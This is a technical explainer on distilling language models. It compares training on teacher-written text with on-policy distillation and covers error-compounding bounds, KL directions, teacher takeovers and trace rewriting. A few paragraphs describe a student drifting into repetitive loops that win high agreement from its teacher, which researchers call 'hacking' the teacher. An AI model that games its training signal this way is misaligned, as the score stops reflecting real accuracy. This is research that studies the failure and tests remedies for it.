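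Even with this overlap, a student can learn more from a teacher's scores than from outcome rewards. Fu and colleagues trained the same student on the same problem with each signal for 1,000 steps, and distillation improved its accuracy more than twice as much as GRPO did. The advantage remained when they compared runs with equal numbers of generated tokens. The student soon solved the problem in almost every attempt, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from, while the teacher's scores still showed small disagreements.

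## Learning from teacher-written text: errors in unfamiliar states

In off-policy distillation, a student trains only on text the teacher wrote. When the student later writes on its own, it must continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Classical theory shows that the harm from those mistakes can grow with the square of the text's length. Newer theory rules out this quadratic growth for a student that can represent its teacher exactly. In practice, small models often improve greatly by training on teacher text even when they can't represent the teacher exactly.

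### Bits about the wrong prefixes

Suppose a teacher adds up a column of numbers and writes the running total after each one. A student could predict the next total by adding the new number to the last written total, or by adding up all the numbers so far again. Because the teacher never makes a mistake, both rules fit its text perfectly, so the text carries zero bits of information about which rule is better, however long the column is.

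The student can compute each running total from the previous one or by adding up the whole column again, and the choice matters once it writes a wrong total. If it writes 45 instead of 54, the first method makes every later total 9 too low, while the second gives the right total on the next line.

Counting the bits in a teacher's text weights each prefix by how often the teacher writes it, but what the student learns about continuing a prefix helps only when the student writes that prefix. The teacher's and student's prefix frequencies can differ more in longer texts, because each mistake the student makes becomes part of the prefix for every later token.

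### Quadratic growth

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this problem for programs that learn to play video games by copying an expert. They proved that the learner's mistakes can make it perform worse than the expert by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps.

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher at step $t$, measured in states the teacher reached. For a language model, the state is the prefix. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all $T$ steps, and suppose a bad step costs at most 1. Until their first disagreement, student and teacher pass through the same states, so the probability that they first disagree at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the student may be in a state unlike any in its training data, and it could go wrong at every remaining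 step, which costs at most $T$. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,T = J(\text{teacher}) + \varepsilon T^2$$

Suppose the student in the running-total example always adds the next number to the last total and makes one error per 1,000 additions. Each error makes only one total wrong when the student works from the teacher's prefixes. When it works from its own, total number $t$ is right only if all $t$ additions were right, ignoring errors that cancel out. The expected number of wrong totals is then the sum of $1 - 0.999^t$ over the column.

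| Numbers in the column (T) | Wrong totals on the teacher's prefixes (εT) | Wrong totals on the student's prefixes | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Lengthening the column from 10 numbers to 100 multiplies the expected number of wrong totals by about 90. For longer columns the number grows more slowly, because the student cannot get more than $T$ totals wrong. With 1,000 numbers, the final total is wrong 63% of the time, although the student scores 99.9% accuracy on the teacher's text.

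*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a similar example from Kääriäinen (2006). The example confirms that quadratic growth does occur in some problems, so no general proof could rule it out without further assumptions.

### Asking the teacher about the student's states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the teacher's advice in the states the student reaches:

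1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the student trains on the demonstrations.
2. The student attempts the task, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the student reached.
3. The program adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the student on everything collected so far, and returns to step 2.

The teacher can also control some of the steps in early rounds, since a poor student wastes labels on states that a better one will never visit. After enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

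$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single student could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

The quantity $uT\varepsilon$ comes from comparing runs in which the student performs the first $t$ steps and the teacher finishes the task. Letting the student perform one more step adds at most $u$ to the cost, and only if the student disagrees with the teacher at that step. Letting the student perform all $T$ steps therefore adds at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states the student itself reaches.

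In the running-total example, a teacher that adds up the whole column again on each line recovers from any wrong total on the next line, so $u$ is 1. DAgger's dataset would show wrong totals followed by right ones, which fit only the rule of adding everything again. If the student learned this rule with an error rate of 0.001, it would get about 1 in 1,000 totals wrong instead of 368 in 1,000. Adding a long column in one go is harder than a single addition, but even an error rate of 1% would produce only 10 wrong totals in 1,000. If the teacher also built on the last total, $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the bound would again be quadratic in $T$.

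Thinking Machines credits DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation. But DAgger gives the student the right action, while the sampled-token version of on-policy distillation only scores the token the student chose.

*DTDD* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to DAgger. It compares student and teacher over short segments of the student's attempt. At the first segment where they disagree strongly, the teacher takes over and writes the rest, and the student learns to imitate that continuation. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, this reached 21.3% on competition maths in about 70 updates, compared with about 180 for on-policy distillation, though both finished near 22%. Fine-tuning on complete teacher solutions before on-policy distillation reached similar accuracy, but took 42.8 hours and 95 million teacher-written tokens, compared with 22.0 hours and 43 million tokens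 for the takeover method. Across the experiments, takeovers tended to help when the teacher could recover from the student's text, as we would expect from the role of $u$ in DAgger's bound.

### When length stops mattering

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given. In 2024, Foster and colleagues instead asked how many demonstrations a student needs, and found conditions under which the answer does not depend on length. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the theorem for text. The student chooses from a class $\Pi$ of candidate models that includes the teacher. It picks the model that gives the highest probability to $n$ independent samples of the teacher's text, which is the same as minimizing the log loss, or surprisal. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

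$$D_H^2(\text{student},\text{teacher}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The Hellinger distance $D_H$ measures how much the probabilities $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ that the teacher and student assign to each complete text $y$ differ. Its square is the sum of $(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)})^2$ over all texts. If a checker gives every text a score between 0 and 1, the student's average score is at most $D_H$ below the teacher's.

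With a million candidates, about 3,400 teacher solutions are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a pass rate within 10 percentage points of the teacher's. The number is the same whether the solutions are 100 or 10,000 tokens long.

This is compatible with quadratic growth for two reasons. First, Ross and Bagnell allow a loss of 1 at every step, whereas a pass-or-fail outcome allows a loss of at most 1 for the whole episode, which reduces their bound from $\varepsilon T^2$ to $\varepsilon T$. Second, longer solutions test each candidate at more steps, which makes it easier to eliminate one with a given error rate per step. The surviving candidate's $\varepsilon$ can therefore fall as $T$ rises, keeping $\varepsilon T$ about the same. In the limit, a student that copies its teacher exactly never leaves the teacher's states, so it doesn't need to know how to recover.

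Language-model distillation meets some of the theorem's assumptions and violates others:

| Assumption | In language-model distillation |
|---|---|
| Training minimizes log loss | Met by ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's tokens |
| The class of candidates does not grow with length | Met, because the same parameters predict every token |
| The whole text gets a score between 0 and 1 | Met by a pass-or-fail checker |
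| The texts are independent samples from the teacher | Often violated, for example if developers keep only correct solutions |
| Training finds the best-fitting candidate | Met only approximately |
| There are many more texts than $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | Violated if every setting of the parameters counts as a candidate |
| The class includes the teacher | Plausible if the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student, usually violated if the student is much smaller |

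The last two assumptions are in tension. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter has so many possible settings that the guarantee of 10 percentage points would require about 18 trillion solutions. A 13-parameter adapter would require only about 29,000, but it is much less likely to be able to reproduce the teacher. So although the theorem explains why length need not matter, it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how much text a developer needs.

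### Students that cannot copy their teacher

Rohatgi and colleagues studied cases where no candidate model matches the teacher, giving the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. They proved that next-token prediction can then choose a model whose squared distance from the teacher is about $T$ times that of the best candidate, up to the maximum possible distance.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher writes a routine solution 999 times in 1,000 and a 1,000-token digression the other time, and the student can become one of two models:

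- **Model A** writes every routine solution correctly but finds the digressions baffling, with 5 bits of extra surprisal per token.
- **Model B** copies the digressions perfectly but gets routine solutions right only half the time, which costs 1 bit each.

Model A's extra loss averages 0.001 × 1,000 × 5 = 5 bits per text, and model B's averages about 1 bit. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors model B, although model A is right almost twice as often. If the digressions were 100 tokens long, model A's extra loss would be 0.5 bits, and training would favor model A.

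Reverse KL on the student's own text would favour model A in both cases, because model A never writes the digressions. But training on the student's text doesn't solve the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that sums a separate loss for each token can do worse by a factor of order $T$ on some problems, even if it queries the teacher at the student's states. A different kind of estimator avoids this factor, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

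Other theorems do favour learning from the student's own text. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Sriraman and colleagues about teachers whose demonstrations contain random errors. Matching the error-free teacher from fixed demonstrations can take a number of examples exponential in the length of the task, while an on-policy algorithm that knows how the errors arise needs only a polynomial number. The paper also cites Viano and colleagues, who showed that a student can match the teacher's performance without being able to represent the teacher's behaviour, provided it can represent the value of each action to the teacher.

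### Fine-tuning a model on its own samples

Fine-tuning a model on its own text removes any difference in ability between student and teacher. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers to general chat requests. The model's score on IF-eval, a test of following instructions, fell at every practical learning rate.

Thinking Machines suggests that the samples match the model only on average. Any finite batch contains slightly too many of some tokens and too few of others, so training on it changes the model a little. The stored samples then come from a slightly different, earlier version of the model, which makes them off-policy, and errors begin to accumulate as they do with a teacher's text.

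The batch noise alone could have lowered the score, so it isn't clear that unfamiliar states did. Training on the same samples with the original model's probabilities as soft labels would help separate these explanations. Those labels would produce no update at the start, so any decline would need another cause.

How much a student forgets may depend more on the learning rate than on who wrote the training text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled larger models into students of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured forgetting on seven unrelated benchmarks. In their main experiments, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001 and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. Whether the student or the teacher had written the text made much less difference.

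In another experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to repair such a loss. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, in one case mixed with 30% chat text that the model had written itself:

| Model | Questions about the documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on documents and chat text | 36% | 79% |
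| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Qwen3-8B's own chat text preserved its chat skills better than text from the larger Qwen3-32B. The source's similarity to the student evidently mattered more for keeping existing behaviour than the source's strength.

### Traces that suit the student

In 2023, before today's reasoning models, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) argued that a student imitating a much stronger teacher can pick up its style and confidence without its factual accuracy, according to Thinking Machines' summary of the paper. The concern about facts has held up better than general pessimism about imitation, because later students learned multi-step procedures from their teachers' written reasoning, known as traces.

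*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models of up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or from larger teachers. Training on a mix of long and short traces, or of traces from larger and smaller teachers, worked better than training on either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later findings that even a small amount of long-trace data can sharply lower a small student's performance, and that the strongest model is not always the best teacher.

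We would expect this if the student lacks the capacity to imitate its teacher, for example because it cannot follow a long argument that a stronger model can. This problem is separate from unfamiliar states, because a trace can be too hard for the student even when every prefix in it is correct. Asking the teacher to label the student's mistakes would not help a student that cannot carry out the teacher's correction.

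*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested how much the match between teacher and student matters by training five students on traces from each of eleven teachers. Results varied strongly among the 55 pairs. Traces from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, produced average maths scores between 14.5% and 54.1%, depending on the student, though some of that range comes from differences in the students' initial ability. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises choosing a teacher to suit the student's current ability instead of taking the strongest one available.

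Developers can also adapt the traces to the student. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps the teacher's answers and trains a generator to write new reasoning for them in the style of the student's model family. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) revises the student's own attempts using the evidence supplied with each question. These revisions keep much of the student's phrasing, and training on them may also teach the student how to continue from prefixes it is likely to write.

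### Large gains from teacher text

Despite these problems, teacher text can turn a model that solves almost nothing into a competent one. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on traces from three commercial models and compared the results with training on questions and answers alone:

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
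| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The untrained scores may understate the model's ability, since a model without fine-tuning often doesn't format its answer as expected. Formatting cannot explain the gap of about 50 points on GSM8K between training on the teacher's reasoning traces and training on bare answers. On the harder MATH problems, traces added only 1 to 5 points over bare answers.

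Larger students learn from much longer solutions. Thinking Machines notes that Qwen2.5-7B reached 55.5% on AIME'24 and Qwen2.5-14B reached 69.7% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. If a solution takes 10,000 tokens and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, a student with a 60% pass rate can make only about one uncorrected mistake per 20,000 tokens. At one per 1,000 tokens, its pass rate would be 0.005%. These students must be very accurate or good at correcting themselves. Reasoning models often check and revise their work as they write, so students may learn from their text how to recover from some mistakes, even though the students wrote none of it.

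Piskorz and colleagues compared the two sources of text most directly. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students, varying only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

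The direction of the KL loss mattered more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% with either source of text and either learning rate, while reverse KL gave 35% to 72%. Reverse KL suits teacher text poorly because it gives little weight to tokens that have low probability under the student. If only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001, forward KL pushes up the student's logit for that token about 100 times as strongly as reverse KL does.

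Training on the student's own text did help on Countdown puzzles harder than those in the training set, with both kinds of KL. Harder puzzles probably lead to more mistakes, and so to more prefixes that a teacher would rarely write. But this advantage did not reliably persist after later training with outcome rewards. The solutions in these experiments were at most about 2,000 tokens long, so the results provide little evidence about tasks with much longer solutions, where more mistakes can accumulate.

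*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) also found that well-tuned off-policy methods could match on-policy distillation when combining several specialists into one student. It cites earlier work in which fine-tuning matched a teacher trained from the same base model, which the student should be able to represent. For agents, however, it cites studies in which single tasks transferred successfully but performance fell when tasks were combined. An agent's wrong action can also change what it reads next, which takes it further from anything in the teacher's text.

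Teacher text can also prepare a student for on-policy distillation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues found that some on-policy runs failed because student and teacher favoured different tokens from the start. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's solutions beforehand made the two models' likely tokens overlap more, and on-policy distillation then succeeded.

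## When the teacher must judge the student's mistakes

On-policy distillation trains a student to continue from its own mistakes, but the teacher must then score text it would rarely write. In one set of experiments, two teachers had lost more than half of their lead over the student by the middle of the student's attempts. Training on such scores can bring a student closer to its teacher's predictions without making it more accurate.

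### What a score measures

In Thinking Machines' frying-pan example, the teacher could solve the problem on its own but didn't penalize the student's wrong final answer, because the answer followed from the text before it. Each score measures how well a token fits the preceding text, so a false statement can score well if it follows from an earlier mistake. The missing penalty does no harm if the teacher penalizes the tokens that caused the mistake. But if it penalizes them only slightly, the rest of the attempt can be wrong and still score well.

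### Prefix failure

In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a common form of this problem, which they call prefix failure. The student's text contains an error that any continuation must take back to reach the right answer. The teacher then divides its probability between continuations that carry on from the error, because that is consistent with the text so far, and continuations that begin a correction with a word such as "Wait" or "Actually".

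Suppose the problem is 2 + 3 × 4 and the student has written "First add 2 and 3, which makes 5." The next word is either "Then", which continues the error, or "Wait".

| Token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Part of forward KL (bits) | Part of reverse KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Then" | 0.60 | 0.99 | −0.43 | +0.72 |
| "Wait" | 0.40 | 0.01 | +2.13 | −0.05 |

Forward KL comes mostly from "Wait", which the teacher often writes, and reverse KL comes mostly from "Then", which the student nearly always writes. The first update raises the student's logit for "Wait" about nine times as much under forward KL as under reverse KL. Jiang and colleagues argue that forward KL can make training unstable because it forces the student toward text it almost never writes, while reverse KL barely teaches the correction.

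In this example, both directions of KL still move the student toward the teacher's 40%, though reverse KL does so slowly. Reverse KL makes the error more likely only if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, for instance 99.9% on "Then".

Learning can be very slow in practice. Yu and colleagues found that the student gave a median probability of about 0.0002 to tokens that the teacher favoured and the student neglected. With four attempts per problem, 95.5% of these tokens had less than a 1% chance of appearing in the training text.

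A second difficulty is that the student's text is fixed before the teacher scores it. Suppose the student went on to write "Then multiply by 4, which makes 20." The teacher may favour "Wait" again at each new sentence. The student then gets several lessons in saying "Wait", but none in what should come next, such as "3 × 4 comes first". Jiang and colleagues conclude that the first "Wait" is the only lesson the student both needs and gets. They add that learning to say "Wait" can still help if the student can finish the correction itself.

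Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pass the Baton*, measured how much that one word helps, using a student with 1.7 billion parameters, a teacher with 4 billion and 128 competition problems. In one attempt, the teacher gave "But" a probability of 74.4% at a point where the student's most likely word was "So". When the researchers inserted only the teacher's single word at such points, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.0%, although the insertions made up 0.35% of the text. Students can evidently complete some corrections once the teacher has started them. Letting the teacher write six more paragraphs each time raised accuracy to 43.6%, still far below the teacher's own 60.6%.

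### How quickly the teacher's lead disappears

*O2PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly tested a teacher on student text by cutting a student's attempts partway through and letting the teacher finish them. It used MATH500 problems, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. Working alone, the teacher solved 85.8% of the problems and the student 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as it continued from longer student prefixes, while the student's accuracy rose as it continued from longer teacher prefixes.

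Some of this change is inevitable. If the prefix is a complete attempt, nothing is left to write, so accuracy must equal that of the model that wrote the prefix. The teacher's curve must therefore fall from 85.8% to about 73.8%, and how early it falls is the important part.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Students Where They Are*, give figures for two other pairs, averaged over five sets of competition problems.

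| Teacher | Alone | After half of the student's attempt | After 90% of it | Student alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.0% | 28.9% | 22.4% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 29.6% |

Halfway through the student's solution, the first teacher kept about a third of its lead over the student, and the second kept a little under half. Zhang and colleagues did not test each teacher on its own half-finished solutions, so they cannot rule out that long prefixes are harder to continue. That test would probably show little decline, because a teacher that finishes a solution it started just produces another of its own solutions.

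These averages combine correct and incorrect attempts, which affect the teacher's accuracy very differently. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, separated the two on four sets of maths problems. Their teacher was the student model itself with a reference solution added to its prompt. As the prefix grew, the teacher's accuracy stayed level or rose when it continued from correct attempts, but fell markedly when it continued from incorrect ones, even though it had the solution. Difficulty alone would not make accuracy fall as the prefix gets longer, although hard problems do produce more of the incorrect attempts.

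The teacher has almost no advantage over the student when it takes over late in a very long attempt. Li and colleagues selected student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens and had the teacher take over at several points. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its completions were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens they were only 2 points more accurate. Students often write this much because they are making no progress, so the teacher's advantage may shrink more slowly in typical attempts.

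All these experiments measure the teacher's final answers, which test its scores only indirectly. A teacher might fail to finish a solution and still give sensible scores to individual tokens. Li and colleagues found that a randomly chosen correct attempt had a higher average score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about three-quarters of the time. This held both for a teacher that improved its student and for one that did not, so scores can carry information about correctness without producing any learning.

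### Training on problems the student fails

If teachers are least reliable after mistakes, a training set full of mistakes should produce poor results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correcting or Continuing?*, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher. They selected 1,034 problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time from a set of 8,000, and trained on 904 of them. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but accuracy on AIME'24 fell too.

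Yang and colleagues report a decline in all eight configurations they counted. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of all eight changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078. This figure overstates the evidence against distillation, because one of the eight used outcome rewards with no teacher and another imitated reference solutions. For the five configurations in the main comparison, the probability is 0.063. The researchers also left out a ninth configuration, in which accuracy recovered after an earlier training stage had lowered it.

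The size of the decline is very uncertain. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The untrained student scored between 40.0% and 46.7% in repeated tests.

To check their code, Yang and colleagues used it to train a model with half a billion parameters on easier problems, and its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 48.2%. But because this test changed both the models and the difficulty, it doesn't show whether the decline came from the failed problems or from a poor match between the two models. Zu and colleagues also distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B, using a training set they had not filtered by difficulty, and the student's average score rose only from 23.4% to 24.9%.

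Other results suggest that training on failed problems is not always harmful. Hou and colleagues' student, which already reasoned much like its teacher, learned as much from eight problems it had never solved as from the full training set. A teacher may therefore give useful scores on failed attempts if their text is familiar enough to the teacher.

### False agreement on repetitive text

The gap between teacher and student can also vanish because the student's text has become trivial to predict. Once a sentence has appeared many times in a row, both models assign the highest probability to repeating it again. Yu and colleagues call this degenerate agreement. One of their student models wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times in an answer to a maths problem.

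The researchers varied the number of repetitions in student-written loops. After 16 repetitions, the KL divergence was 63 times smaller, and the teacher's next-token prediction was also more certain. When the teacher continued from such a loop by always choosing its most likely token, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. During distillation, the share of the student's attempts that contained loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%.

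Yu and colleagues describe this as the student "hacking" the teacher, but with a discount of zero, training does not directly reward loops as that word suggests. The token that starts a loop gets no credit for the close agreement that follows. The student can still get stuck if something pushes it into a loop, because the scores then give it almost no incentive to leave.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, found one such push. Their student and teacher used different tokens to end an answer. The student's end token got an advantage of −22.5 in one batch, so training strongly suppressed it. But the student almost never sampled the teacher's end token, so it did not learn to use that one instead. A student in this position no longer ends its answers and continues into text where the teacher is unreliable.

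The same study shows that one such position can disturb many others, because all positions share the model's parameters. When an update included only one token, that token's probability moved in the direction of its advantage almost every time, compared with only about half the time in ordinary training with many tokens. Among 200 positions examined, the end token alone accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on one another.

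Changing the loss can prevent some of this. Zhang, Liao and colleagues switched to forward KL wherever the student gave too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens, which raised average maths scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the sampled-token method. Yu and colleagues limited the largest penalties and trained the student directly on the teacher's likely tokens. For their most mismatched teacher and student, accuracy rose from 6.9% to about 20%, and the average answer shrank from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

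### Whether reverse KL is "unhackable"

Thinking Machines called reverse KL "unhackable", unlike most reward models. By this it meant that a low KL always corresponds to a high probability of desirable behaviour from the teacher's point of view. There is a version of this claim that one can prove. Let $D$ be the reverse KL over the whole attempt, in nats, which is the sum of the disagreements at every token the student writes. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

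$$\left|\text{student's pass rate} - \text{teacher's pass rate}\right| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

A student with $D$ close to zero must therefore be nearly as accurate as its teacher. But guaranteeing a pass rate within 10 percentage points of the teacher's requires $D$ to be at most 0.02 nats, or 0.00002 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. The looping text in Yu and colleagues' example had a median of 0.0004 nats per token, 20 times that limit.

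Developers usually watch the average per token, which can improve while the attempt gets worse. Suppose a student makes a mistake that adds 10 bits to the total, then repeats a sentence for 10,000 tokens at 0.0006 bits each. The total is 16 bits, or 0.0016 bits per token. A correct solution of 1,000 tokens at 0.01 bits each totals only 10 bits, but its average is about six times as high, so the average makes the loop look much closer to the teacher than the correct solution.

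The claim therefore holds for a very low KL over entire attempts, provided that the teacher itself behaves well, but not for the measure that developers use during training. Yang and colleagues' students moved closer to their teacher and became less accurate. In the loops, the teacher gave the student's text a high probability only because of the prefix the student had supplied.

### Cutting attempts short

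The simplest remedy is to ignore the later part of an attempt. Later scores also tend to repeat earlier ones, so dropping them loses less information than the number of tokens suggests. Li and colleagues compared six length limits for a 1.5-billion-parameter student over 200 steps. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. Limits of 500 and 1,000 provided too few scores, and at 10,000 and 15,000 the agreement between teacher and student collapsed late in training. At the 15,000-token limit, the student became erratic first at the end of its attempts and then earlier in them.

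Zu and colleagues found that training on the first 20% of each attempt worked better than training on all of it, while training on the last 20% worked worse than either. Redundancy among the scores cannot alone explain this, because the first and last 20% would then have worked about equally well. One explanation is that the teacher is more reliable near the start. Another is that the two models disagreed most there, which left more to correct. Training on only the first 20% saves no generation time, because the cutoff depends on the attempt's full length and the student must therefore finish it.

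If a checker is available, developers can shorten only the incorrect attempts. Wang and colleagues trained on whole correct attempts with forward KL, and on only the first 100 tokens of incorrect ones with reverse KL. With Qwen3-4B, this raised the average on three maths competitions to 64.9%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary self-distillation. Cutting every attempt at 100 tokens gave lower scores, so the later parts of correct attempts were useful. Training on maths with this method also lowered the model's coding score from 60.3% to 54.1%, while ordinary self-distillation lowered it to 49.2%.

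### Handing over or rewriting

Cutting an attempt removes unreliable scores but doesn't show the student how to recover. Xu and colleagues therefore let the teacher take over briefly while the student is writing. The teacher takes over when its most likely next token is a word such as "But" or "Wait" and no such word is among the student's five most likely tokens. The teacher writes that word and three more paragraphs, which average 23 tokens each, and then the student resumes. The attempt ends after the second takeover, and the student trains on the whole text.

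They compared this method with several others on eight maths benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from each run:

| Training text | Average accuracy | Average tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 24.8% | – |
| Full student attempts | 41.2% | 4,658 |
| Student attempts up to 4,096 tokens | 45.5% | 2,709 |
| Student attempts up to the first handover point | 43.5% | – |
| Student attempts with up to two handovers | 47.0% | 2,296 |
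| Teacher's rewrites of student attempts | 30.7% | 2,785 |

Handovers produced the best student and halved the training text. But the fixed limit of 4,096 tokens, which needs no teacher during generation, achieved about three quarters of the gain. Stopping at the first handover point worked less well than the fixed limit, so the text after that point must still have been useful for training. A single handover followed by a stop reached 46.3%, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the teacher's correction.

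In tests without training, a takeover of fixed length gave 42.0% accuracy at the earliest opportunities, but 34.0% and then 29.5% as the researchers delayed it. Allowing four handovers in training instead of two lowered the final score to 44.0%, perhaps because the text then differed too much from the student's own writing. The method requires both models to run together during generation, and it depends on a list of English words that signal a change of mind.

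He and colleagues' takeover method avoids the word list by measuring disagreement over a whole segment of text. After 120 steps, it reached 20.8%, while variants that reacted to single tokens, used a different loss for the teacher's text, or did both reached 10.2% to 16.8%. When attempts could run to 15,000 tokens, takeovers made the largest gradients 8.6 times smaller and left accuracy about the same. For agents, takeovers raised the best scores by 4.8 points on simulated household tasks and 4.1 points on coding.

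Rewriting goes further and replaces the student's whole attempt. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the teacher reads the finished attempt and writes a corrected version that keeps its structure. The student then trains on that version with forward KL, so it learns from the corrected reasoning all the way to the answer. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 26.9% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 25.3% for ordinary on-policy distillation. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 37.9%, compared with 35.8%.

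The method needs a second round of generation for every problem, but the rewrites are shorter than the originals, which saved enough time in one self-distillation run to make the total time almost equal. As an alternative, Jiang and colleagues had the student attempt each problem eight times and trained it only on the successful attempts. That took 7.8 times as long and worked less well.

These gains are hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' comparison, in which rewriting scored 30.7%, worse even than the 33.2% from ordinary fine-tuning on teacher text. Xu and colleagues report that many rewrites were visibly edited and did not read like natural solutions. Their teacher was also half the size of the one Jiang and colleagues used for these students. Each group got its best results with its own method, so an independent comparison would be more informative than either group's results.

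### Training the teacher on student text

Developers can also train the teacher to handle the student's text instead of changing the text. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, the researchers cut student attempts at random points, had the teacher finish them, and rewarded the teacher for correct final answers. They then froze the teacher and ran ordinary on-policy distillation.

The teachers became much better at recovering from students' mistakes. Starting from the halfway point of student attempts, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 37.1% to 43.4%. The students improved by less, with average scores 3.8 and 3.0 points higher than with the original teachers. In a third pair, whose teacher was the student after reinforcement learning, the gain was 0.8 points.

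For the first two pairs, the researchers also trained a teacher with the same amount of reinforcement learning on complete problems. Students did better with the teachers trained on student prefixes, so the gain did not come simply from additional training. With DeepSeek, distillation was worthwhile only after the teacher was trained on student prefixes, since the original teacher had raised the student's score by just 0.6 points.

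This remedy requires a checker and a full stage of reinforcement learning before distillation. It can also make the teacher worse at its original task. Qwen3-4B lost 6.6 points when solving problems from the start, but it taught its student better than before. So a teacher's skill at solving problems alone is a poor guide to how well it can teach.

### Compatible teachers

Li and colleagues propose two conditions for on-policy distillation to work. The teacher must have learned something that the student has not, which is why additional reinforcement learning improves a teacher. The two models must also reason in compatible ways, so that the student's text is not too different from what the teacher would produce.

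To test compatibility, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers that had broadly similar scores. One was the standard Qwen3-4B. The other was Qwen3-4B-Base after GRPO training, which they expected to reason more like the student because it came directly from a base model. The GRPO-trained teacher produced the better student, and its most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start. Both teachers later overlapped with the student to a similar degree, but the difference in accuracy remained, so a poor match early in training seems to do lasting harm.

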